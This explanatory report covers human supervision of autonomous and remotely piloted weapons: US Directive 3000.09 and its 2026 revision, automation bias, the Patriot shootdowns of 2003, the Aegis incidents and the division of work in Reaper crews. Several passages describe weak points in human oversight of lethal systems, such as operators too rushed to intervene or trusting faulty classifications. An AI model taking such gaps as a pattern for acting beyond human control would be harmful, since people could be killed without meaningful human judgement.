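# Human supervisors of autonomous military systems: the technical expertise they need and how their command is organised

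## Supervision, command and the rules on training

Armed forces use a growing number of aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and missiles that carry out part of a mission without a person steering them. Some only follow a route or hold a position, while others find targets and attack them. The US Department of Defense uses the term *autonomous weapon system* for a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Many military drones fall outside that definition because a remote operator makes every decision about targets, and some weapons within it use no artificial intelligence, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

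People remain responsible for what autonomous military systems do. The *operator* is the person at the controls or display of one or more systems during a mission. A *supervisor* is anyone, operator or commander, who watches over an autonomous system and has the authority to change or stop what it does. Armed forces must decide what supervisors need to know, especially about software that has learned from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. They must also decide how to divide authority and technical knowledge among operators, commanders and engineers.

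### One mission from planning to review

In this example, an air force wants to destroy mobile missile launchers along forty kilometres of road behind the front. It sends four uncrewed aircraft, each with a camera, two small missiles and software that recognises launchers in the camera's images. Real forces divide the work in different ways, but they all need people to do most of the tasks below.

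Developers and testers are the first supervisors, and they finish most of their work long before the mission. Developers choose the pictures from which the software learns, set the score above which it reports a launcher, and decide whether an aircraft that loses its radio link circles, flies home or carries on. Testers then fly the system against real and dummy vehicles and count how often it misses a launcher and how often it mistakes a lorry for one. Both groups can still change almost anything at this stage, but to change the right things they need to know the place where the aircraft will fight, including its weather, the enemy's decoys and the vehicles that civilians drive there. They usually know it only in outline.

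A senior commander, here the general in charge of air operations in the region, decides whether to use the system. She sets the area, the hours and the type of target, and decides whether a person must approve each attack. She needs to know the error rates that the testers measured and the conditions under which they measured them, but she does not need to read code. She also needs a sense of the harm a mistake would do on this road, which refugees may be using at night.

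Below the general, a mission commander plans and runs a single mission. He chooses the routes, the number of aircraft per operator and the conditions under which he will call the mission off. He has to know how the aircraft behave at the limits she has set, such as whether an aircraft that crosses the area's boundary during an attack breaks off or completes the attack.

The day before a mission, a technical officer (an engineer in uniform, or a contractor who works beside the unit) checks that the aircraft carry the software version that passed testing. She also compares the forecast with the test conditions. If the testers worked in summer and snow has fallen since, the measured error rates may no longer hold, and she can advise the mission commander to ground the aircraft or to require approval for every attack. In this work, called *technical oversight*, people who understand how a system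 works check that it is fit for the task and still behaves as tested. The officer can change the mission only if she has the authority to stop it or the commander listens to her.

Once the aircraft are airborne, the operator watches four camera feeds. He can approve or refuse an attack, turn an aircraft away, or stop all four aircraft, but he cannot retrain the software or enlarge the area. He needs to know what the marks on his display mean, what tends to fool the recogniser, and which actions the aircraft will take unless he intervenes.

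The unit later learns that one aircraft hit a fuel lorry. The operator describes what he saw, and the technical officer takes the recording and the software's scores from the aircraft. The developers get the pictures, the testers repeat their trials with snow, and the general decides whether the other aircraft may fly in the meantime. If nobody in the unit can read the recording, the general has to decide without knowing whether the software, the plan or the operator's attention was at fault.

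The operator saw the lorry but could do little except say no, while the people who could have changed the most about the system knew the least about this mission.

### In the loop and on the loop

The effect of the operator's power to refuse depends on the arrangement. With a *human in the loop*, the system acts only when a person approves, while with a *human on the loop*, it acts unless a person stops it. An overloaded operator loses targets in the first arrangement and lets through unexamined attacks in the second. Suppose an aircraft announces a target and fires twenty seconds later unless the operator objects, and he needs twelve seconds to call up the picture, compare it with the map and decide. He has time to check one target, but checking two announced together takes twenty-four seconds, so the aircraft fires at the second before he has finished checking it. If the aircraft had needed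 his approval, it would have held its fire, and the second target might have escaped.

The main American rules on such weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Its categories roughly match this distinction but use different terms. A *semi-autonomous* weapon system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. If the operator in the example tells his aircraft to attack any launcher of a certain type on the road, he has not selected targets in the directive's sense, so the aircraft are operating as autonomous weapon systems. On-the-loop supervision corresponds to the *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon system, which lets the operator end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.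 The operator can no longer do so after *loss of link*, when the radio or satellite connection to the system breaks, and the only human decisions still guiding the system are those made before take-off.

An operator with the time and authority to object may still not do so. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. It can lead the operator to approve an attack on the fuel lorry because the software labels it "launcher", although the picture shows a tanker. It can also lead him to overlook a launcher in plain view because the software has not marked it. Experienced people make both mistakes. The mistakes become more likely after a long run of correct outputs, because the operator has learned that checking rarely changes anything. The bias also matters more when the operator is on the loop, since doing nothing then amounts to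 agreeing.

### Command, control and mission command

Different people can hold command and control, although military writers usually join the two in one phrase. *Command* is the authority to decide and the responsibility for the result, and *control* is monitoring and correcting what follows. In the example, the general and the mission commander hold command, while the operator has a share of control. He may stop an attack but may not add a class of target. Software can take over part of control, such as keeping an aircraft inside its area, but not command, because nobody can hold a program responsible for a result.

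Many Western armed forces also teach *mission command*, in which the superior states the purpose and the limits and the subordinate chooses the method. The general tells the mission commander to keep launchers off the road until dawn and leaves the rest to him. If the launchers turn up on a parallel track, he can work out what she would want. An autonomous aircraft cannot be relied on to do that, so somebody has to translate the purpose into coordinates, hours, target classes and scores. Any part of the purpose that these settings leave out cannot guide the aircraft when the situation changes. Mission command over autonomous systems therefore needs a subordinate who understands both the superior's purpose and the settings that represent it.

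Since 2021, US Air Force doctrine has called for *centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution*, where the older version called for centralised control. One air commander sets priorities for the whole region, because aircraft are few and every ground unit wants them. Several command posts share the work of directing the aircraft, so that losing one post or its communications does not stop operations. Crews decide how to carry out their tasks. With uncrewed aircraft, software does part of the execution. The formula does not specify whether technical knowledge is distributed along with authority, and a small forward post may control a system whose engineers are all at headquarters or at the manufacturer.

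### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version took effect on 25 January. It covers the design, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not unarmed vehicles, mines or cyber operations. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate". Exercising this judgement need not mean approving each shot. A commander may exercise it beforehand, when choosing the place, the hours and the weapon.

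The Department of Defense requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, in doctrine and in the tactics and procedures for its use, so that they can exercise that judgement and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement. The services must also set up training and review it periodically, so that both operators and commanders understand how the system's autonomy functions, what it can do and where it fails under realistic conditions, including those an enemy deliberately creates. The certification requirement covers only operators, so the general in the example, who decides whether the aircraft fly at all, must understand their limits but does not have to be certified.

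The directive does not specify training hours, a syllabus or an examination. It comes closest to requiring knowledge of machine learning when it repeats one of the department's ethical principles for AI, that relevant personnel should have "an appropriate understanding of the technology", of how developers built it and of how to operate it. Each service must decide which personnel are relevant and how much understanding is appropriate. The requirements for testers are somewhat more specific, since the under secretary for research and engineering must maintain certification and curricula for them.

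The rules on procedures are more concrete. The display must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will, report the system's status, and give clear steps for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end it or request further input from the operator.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapon systems before formal development, and three must approve them before fielding. At the second review, the officials verify that adequate training exists and that operators and commanders use it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are weapons with an operator on the loop that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks on short notice, provided they do not select people as targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review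 for urgent military need. The imagined aircraft would have to pass it because they go out to search for targets.

Combatant commanders, the senior officers who direct American operations in a region or a field such as transport, must use a weapon in keeping with its design, testing, operator training and approval. Before fielding, the reviewing officials must verify that monitoring is in place to detect changes in environment, such as snow on the road, or in data or use that could cause failures. The service that owns the weapon runs the monitoring together with the Pentagon's testing officials. The directive does not assign a technical officer in the unit to compare the weather with the test report the day before an operation.

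It is uncertain whether anyone monitors these systems in practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials on ten military AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). We cannot tell from this how common the gap is, because the GAO covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage and not all of them weapons. The Pentagon's responsible AI division, which could help to close the gap, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the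 paper that the shortage could make it harder to teach troops the limits of AI systems and when not to defer to a machine.

### The revision of 2026 and the new targeting doctrine

The 2023 text may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The directive previously had no fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Searches up to early December 2026 found no new text. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a version that it has not made public, so it is unknown what an update would change about training.

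The memorandum requires the update to respect the chain of command and fit a general policy that AI systems be reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. A separate clause gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to create a curriculum on AI for national security. It is meant to teach relevant personnel to use AI systems according to the rules and to keep up with what current AI can and cannot do. This curriculum is broader than the directive's training on a particular weapon, and an officer could complete it without learning how snow affects a particular recogniser.

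American officials' accounts of their own policy also differ from its text. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The phrase does not occur in the 2023 version, which expressly provides for weapons that select and engage targets without further operator input. The Senate's defence bill, which had not reached the floor when NOTUS reported in June, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgement, but it does not define that judgement either. Any new text will also have to fit a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027.

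The first document to change was the Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure American forces use to decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved the revision in April 2026. The document is unclassified but not public, so this account relies on a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". The supervisor would then move from in the loop to on the loop, and perhaps out of it.

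This is a forecast in a planning document and does not authorise any particular weapon. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The same doctrine calls for caution about over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and it leaves commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks whatever tool they use. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Commanders would therefore have the same responsibility but less time to intervene, so more would depend on what they and their operators had learned about the system beforehand.

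### British and international wording

The United Kingdom's defence ministry asks for "appropriate human oversight" in its 2024 rules on military AI, and its wider policy refers to meaningful human control through involvement suited to the context, according to The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army. Like the American formula, the British one lets the degree of involvement vary with circumstances, though "control" suggests continuing influence over the weapon, while "judgment" can be complete before launch. Forty-two states backed meaningful human control in a joint statement to the UN expert group on these weapons in September 2025. None of these phrases specifies what a supervisor has to learn. The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Before the review conference of November 2026, the experts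 had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people. A ban on unpredictable weapons would affect training more directly than the phrases about oversight and control, because a commander could comply only if she, or someone she trusted, knew the system well enough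 to foresee what it would attack.

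## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot is a ground-based system that defends troops, bases and cities against aircraft and missiles. It could already select a target and fire without further action by its crew, so it was one of the earliest weapons whose human supervision was tested in war.

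### How a battery works

A battery consists of a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew sits at displays. A battalion headquarters above it coordinates several batteries and passes them information from elsewhere.

When the radar detects an object, the software follows it as a *track* and compares its speed, position, flight path and emissions with stored criteria. The battery also sends the object a radio query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. This system is called *identification friend or foe* (IFF). If the transponder has failed, the aircraft cannot answer and is as silent as an enemy missile. The software then classifies the track, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars), and shows the matching symbol on the display.

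In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the threatening tracks and an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. In both modes, the crew's task is to supply information the software lacks, such as where friendly aircraft are expected and what other units can see.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the United States built to stop Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Patriot operates lower down, among airliners and friendly jets, where a track is much harder to identify. Hawley describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, because it gives the crew few points at which to influence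 an engagement. His early studies also found the software too *brittle* for ordinary air threats, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode.

In the Gulf War of 1991, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no battery shot one down, and the Army became more confident in the automatic mode. It then staffed the crews with less experienced people and gave them less training. In 1992 Hawley warned system and training developers that they were relying too much on the automatic mode, but his warning had no effect. By 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety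 and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Tornado bombers were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second, carrying a pilot and a navigator, had just begun its descent. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened next.

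An American Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The descending Tornado met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the display showed it as a missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, and they fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard instantly. The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

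Most of the failures happened before that minute began. The Tornado's IFF transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The ground crew had tested the transponder before take-off, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The airmen had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew that theirs had failed.

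The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no access to the wider picture of the airspace. The board believed that with this picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, so the battery could query only in Mode 4, the encrypted form.

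The engineers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types in use worldwide, so a wide range of flight paths met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It found the crew fully trained, but their training had covered recognising generic threats, not spotting false alarms. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and nobody faced discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

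According to the British account, the crew launched the missile rather than failing to stop an automatic launch. CSET also notes that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Human confirmation made little difference when the operator's main evidence was the symbol he was supposed to check.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch, and batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

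On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery mistook Lieutenant Nathan White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, reported a missile and concluded that it was itself among the targets. Each report made the operators at all three sites more confident that they were tracking a missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) attributes this account to Central Command, whose summary did not explain how anyone had mistaken a jet for a much faster missile.

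Hawley gives a different account, in which the track was false and investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, who ran the engagement from the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning to prepare for a launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know this would happen or did not remember it under pressure. The interceptor, a PAC-3, switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight. With no ballistic missile to find, it homed in on White's aircraft.

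The two versions differ on whether the centre ordered a launch, and only in Central Command's did two batteries report the same missile. Hawley led the Army Research Laboratory's assessment of the shootings, so his explanation of the modes deserves weight, although he published this account fourteen years later and calls it a mostly personal story. He also reports that an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile. Central Command told reporters that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the reprimand may never have been issued. Its summary did find that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures but gave no details, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

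If the interference that Hawley describes also affected the second battery's radar, that battery's report was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same interference can make both radars show a missile that does not exist.

### What the Defense Science Board found

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, studied Patriot's performance in the war. Its full report is classified, but it published a summary. The task force judged Patriot a substantial success as a defence against missiles. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended; eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. The task force also counted a third case of friendly fire, in which the crew of an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery they believed to be Iraqi.

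The task force identified three shortfalls, two of which went beyond Patriot. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. The services' air defence systems also shared far less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". The third shortfall was in Patriot itself, whose procedures, displays and software were better suited to heavy missile attacks than to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

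This mattered because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in thirty days, more than 4,000 for each Iraqi missile. Suppose the software recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile. It would still raise about eight false alarms, almost as many as there were real attacks. If a crew fired at every alarm, nearly half its targets would be friendly. The same error rate would hardly matter in a mass missile attack with few friendly aircraft about. The actual share was lower, as two of the eleven ballistic missile engagements Hawley counts, or 18 per cent, were the friendly-fire shootings. The public reports do not give the number of false alarms on which crews held their fire.

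The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, improving the flow of information between air defence systems and giving operators more oversight and control of Patriot's major actions. It also called for extra protection for returning aircraft, such as safe corridors. Giving operators more control would require changes to software and displays as well as training.

### Drill and judgement

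In 2004 Major General Michael Vane commanded Fort Bliss, then the home of the Army's air defence school. He described a crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and asked how the crew could be vigilant at the right moment. His question led to Hawley's assessment, which concluded that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Hawley argues that before the war the Army trained operators mainly to get them certified for a place in the crew rotation. Instructors judged them by whether they carried out set procedures correctly, and the Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills". Such a drill teaches an operator what to do when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appears, but not when that symbol is likely to be wrong, because he practises with symbols that are right. In Hawley's view, this made the operators brittle in the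 same way as the software, able to deal with situations that somebody had foreseen but unreliable in others.

Hawley proposed longer, hands-on training built around difficult cases, so that trainees would learn from experience when to trust the system and when to look harder. They would also have to understand how the control software turns a setting into an action, knowledge the tactical director had lacked. He wanted crews to stay in their jobs long enough to become proficient, although the Army's personnel system moves them on sooner. He also wanted Patriot units to become more like air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and carrier flight decks, where people keep looking for small errors even when nothing has gone wrong for a long time.

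Hawley's work supports better training, but he does not claim that it would be enough or that it would have saved either aircraft. People are poor at watching a display for hours when nothing unusual happens, and slow to take over when something does. Simulators help, but it is hard to train anyone for the extreme situations in which intervention matters most. After 35 years, Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for supervisors of such a system, and he considers it in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably. He is more certain that poor training turns an automated system into a fully automated one, even with a person at the console.

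Hawley also does not want crews to distrust the system on principle. Operators who insisted on checking every track could be overwhelmed during a large salvo of ballistic missiles. They need to recognise whether they are facing such a salvo or a situation like that of 2003, when there were a few missiles among thousands of friendly flights.

### Changes after 2003

After White's death, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, first responded by forbidding crews to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Crews often have too little time to ask before a ballistic missile hits, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war, according to Hawley, but there were no more missiles to shoot down. The Air Force still held the authority over firing when Hawley wrote in 2017.

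The Army later added more checks to the engagement process and put incidents like those of 2003 into its courses. Instructors began teaching trainees how to confirm or refute the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may have been the Army's acceptance that Patriot is not always right.

Hawley was less satisfied with the rest. The Army had not lengthened training substantially. It had added most of the new material to old courses, and crews still left their posts too early. During operational tests of new Patriot software, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when operators faced something they had not trained for. Hawley gives no figures for these errors, and the Army may have changed its training since 2017.

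Testing a crew's judgement also requires more objects in the air than a firing range usually has. A successful shot at a single target missile is little indication of how operators would sort hundreds of tracks. In 2005 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, advised that evaluating Patriot at battalion level required simulators that load the system with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

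### Aegis and the Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job from cruisers and destroyers, and it can also fire without human action. In the CSET study, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that the two systems work in much the same way but differ in how the two services use them.

Judging by Hawley's description of Patriot's automatic mode, its crews have less precise control over what to automate than Aegis crews do. Aegis divides its automation into functions that the Navy calls doctrines. Crews can activate the identification doctrines separately or together. One sends IFF queries to tracks within a chosen area, another assigns identities by speed, course, location and IFF reply, and a third removes false tracks such as weather clutter from the display. For engagements, one doctrine alerts operators to threats and leaves the firing to them, while another, Auto-Special, fires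 at any track that meets set parameters unless somebody stops it. A ship's crew can therefore automate the routine queries and handle the rest themselves.

Patriot and Aegis crews also work differently. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. The Army's 2002 guidance told Patriot crews to fight in automatic mode by default, while Navy training puts the responsibility on the people on watch and warns them that equipment fails. A 1991 Navy manual says that the IFF may not be working properly and that crews should have as many aircraft as possible look at an unidentified contact.

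The contrast has limits, because the same manual says that the crew must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives. A Navy crew following that rule might well have fired at the Tornado, which had not replied and seemed about a minute away. The manual also urges sailors to train until their actions become "almost second nature", which sounds rather like the drills for which investigators criticised the Army.

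The worst Aegis accident predates all of this guidance. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. According to CSET, Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. If so, the operators acted against the machine's correct output, which is the opposite of automation bias. A Navy that prefers human judgement is exposed to that kind of error, particularly when the humans are under attack and expecting worse.

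The system was probably partly to blame. Correct data in a computer are of little use if the display makes them easy to misread in a fight. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and the Patriot shootings as two of four cases for a theory that traces military accidents to how armed forces buy and develop software.

A more recent accident also suggests that the Navy's approach does not solve the problem. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, fired at two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea. One missile hit, and both airmen ejected and survived. According to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, which summarises the Navy's investigation, IFF and Link 16, the data network that connects ships and aircraft, had been failing for weeks, and Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. Gettysburg's watch believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and had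 tagged the two jets as "unknown". Investigators blamed, among other things, a false belief that IFF and the data link were working. The cruiser had spent nearly 60 per cent of its time under way apart from its carrier, and one official complained that a two-day joint exercise left no time to learn from mistakes. The Navy also found that the cruiser lacked forceful backup, which in practice means people willing to challenge a mistaken decision, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

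These accidents show that both Aegis and Patriot crews are vulnerable when IFF and data links fail and nobody realises it. The accidents are too few, and happened in conditions too different, to show which service's approach is safer.

### Expertise or equipment

The Tornado's crew would have survived with a working transponder. The Ministry of Defence concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement, whatever the Patriot operators knew. A cockpit warning of the fault would at least have let the airmen use the procedure for failed IFF. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the shooting. That seems too strong, since the software classified the aircraft as a missile partly because the reply was missing, and the Patriot crew then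 chose to fire. Proper communications would probably have helped too. Mode 1 codes are less certain to have helped. The board counted their absence as a contributory factor, but a power failure that disabled Mode 4 may also have disabled Mode 1.

Operators who had practised with false alarms might have known that a descending aircraft can briefly resemble an anti-radiation missile, and waited a little for the track to change. Waiting would have risked their own lives if the missile was real. People outside the battery could have spared them this choice. Whoever approved the classification criteria could have narrowed them for Iraq, and the airspace planners could have accounted for the batteries' positions when they set the return routes.

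By Hawley's account, knowledge of the system mattered more in the F/A-18 case. A tactical director who had rehearsed with launchers on standby and the software in automatic would have known what his order would do. The director in this case also had the kind of communications that the Tornado's attackers lacked, though according to Central Command these spread the error from one site to another. More training would not have removed the interference, but operators who knew about it might have asked whether the second report was independent of the first. Better design could have protected even a director who forgot his training, for example by requiring a separate command to fire after the launchers became ready.

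### From programmed rules to learned ones

Because engineers wrote Patriot's criteria, investigators could establish after the Tornado was lost that the criteria were too broad, and recommend narrower ones. Software that has learned to recognise targets from examples has no comparable list of rules to read. Its developers can retrain it or raise the score at which it reports a target, but they then have to test it again to find out what else has changed. The lack of readable rules also makes it harder to train a supervisor. Instructors could have shown a Patriot operator which flight paths produce the symbol for an anti-radiation missile. For a learned system, they need a collection of its actual mistakes, gathered under conditions like those of the coming mission.

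With both kinds of software, if real targets are rare, even a system with a low error rate can be wrong in a large share of its alarms, so a supervisor needs to know roughly how many targets and how many harmless objects to expect. Agreement between systems can also mislead operators in both cases. Two aircraft that use the same trained model may make the same mistake about the same lorry, and an operator who treats their reports as independent would become falsely confident, as the crews near Karbala did, according to Central Command.

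Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, treats brittleness and opacity as design problems rather than operator problems, and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. The Patriot record supports much of this. The crew that fired at the Tornado had no say in the criteria, and the automatic mode had existed for decades before the war. But training and procedures had also contributed to the shootings, and the Army changed both after 2003. Hawley thinks the best time to make changes is earlier, when engineers can watch experienced operators use a prototype and still alter it. The Pentagon usually fixes the requirements first and leaves most of the serious testing until the design is nearly complete, when there is rarely time or money to change it.

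## Predator and Reaper crews: who was qualified and how the work was divided

The MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, are *remotely piloted aircraft*, which have no crew on board and are flown or directed over a data link. The US Air Force retired the Predator in 2018 but still flies the Reaper, mostly to watch people and places for long periods and sometimes to attack them. Neither is an autonomous weapon system, since the crew chooses the targets and attacks them. A Reaper crew may watch the same house for days and must classify what it sees without software doing so first, whereas a Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to check a classification that software had made. Arguments about Predator and Reaper crews have therefore been more about people than software, especially how much of a pilot's training the work requires and whether an enlisted airman may hold the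 authority that goes with it.

### One aircraft, two control stations

Two people run a Reaper from a ground control station. The pilot, usually an officer, flies the aircraft and releases its weapons. The sensor operator, who is enlisted, points the cameras and other sensors and holds the laser on the target while a guided missile is in flight. An intelligence coordinator in the squadron passes on reports and questions, and intelligence analysts, often at another base, study the video. They cannot steer the aircraft or fire its weapons, but they influence what the pilot believes he is looking at.

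The Air Force also divides the flying between two crews, an arrangement it calls *remote split operations* (GAO, *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, 2020). A launch and recovery crew at an overseas airfield handles take-off and landing, and a mission crew in the United States flies the aircraft by satellite the rest of the time.

The satellite link is too slow for landing by hand. A communications satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a pilot's command takes about a quarter of a second to reach the aircraft, and the picture showing its effect takes as long to come back. Video processing and ground networks add to this half-second. If the total delay is one and a half seconds, an aircraft approaching the runway at 50 metres per second moves 75 metres before the pilot sees the effect of the last correction, so it is easy to overcorrect. The launch crew is close enough to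 use a direct radio link with almost no delay.

This division keeps most of the people at home. According to GAO, it reduces the number of people overseas, allows several aircraft to be flown from one place, and simplifies command and supply. It also uses launch crews efficiently, since they are needed only at the start and end of each flight.

Crews have to hand the aircraft over at least twice per flight, and each time they must pass on both the controls and their knowledge of the situation. An accident in April 2006 shows how passing on the controls can go wrong, although it happened between two consoles in one station. US Customs and Border Protection was flying a Predator B, a civil version of the Reaper, near the Mexican border when the pilot's console froze. He moved control to the console beside it. A lever there that had been adjusting the camera now controlled the engine, and its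 position cut off the fuel. The checklist required him to match the levers before switching, but he had not. Familiarity with this console would have helped him more than general flying skill.

What a crew has learned during its shift is harder to hand over. Airmen told GAO that they had stayed over a target for 20 hours and flown for 8 to 12 hours at a time, so two or three mission crews may share one flight. For example, the first crew might see a man carry a long object onto a roof in the morning and recognise it as a pipe because he spends an hour repairing a water tank with it. The crew that takes over at noon would see a man on a roof beside a long object. The recording would show him making the repair, but it would help only if somebody mentioned it or had time to look.

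### What a distant crew can know

Critics say that remote crews see the world "through a soda straw". When the sensor operator zooms in on a target, the crew loses sight of the surroundings, and a civilian can walk into the danger area unnoticed. In *RPAS*, Killeen and Jordan, an RAF officer and an academic, reply that pilots of crewed aircraft have the same problem. Those pilots also watch a targeting screen while the weapon is in the air, and by then the target is often hidden beneath the fuselage.

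Killeen and Jordan add that, besides watching its own camera, a Reaper crew can rewind the recording, compare it with the squadron's archive, open maps and satellite pictures, read new intelligence, and talk to headquarters and to the controllers with the troops on the ground. If this becomes too much for two people, others can walk into the station and help, which nobody can do in a fighter.

The two authors establish what a crew has available, but they are less informative about how well crews use it, because they offer no measurements and openly aim to correct what they regard as myths about drones. The battery that shot down the Tornado had too little information, whereas a Reaper crew has to decide which of a dozen sources to believe. Each additional person on the network may know something useful but may also pass on a guess that the pilot mistakes for an observation, a danger that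 became plain in the Uruzgan strike of 2010.

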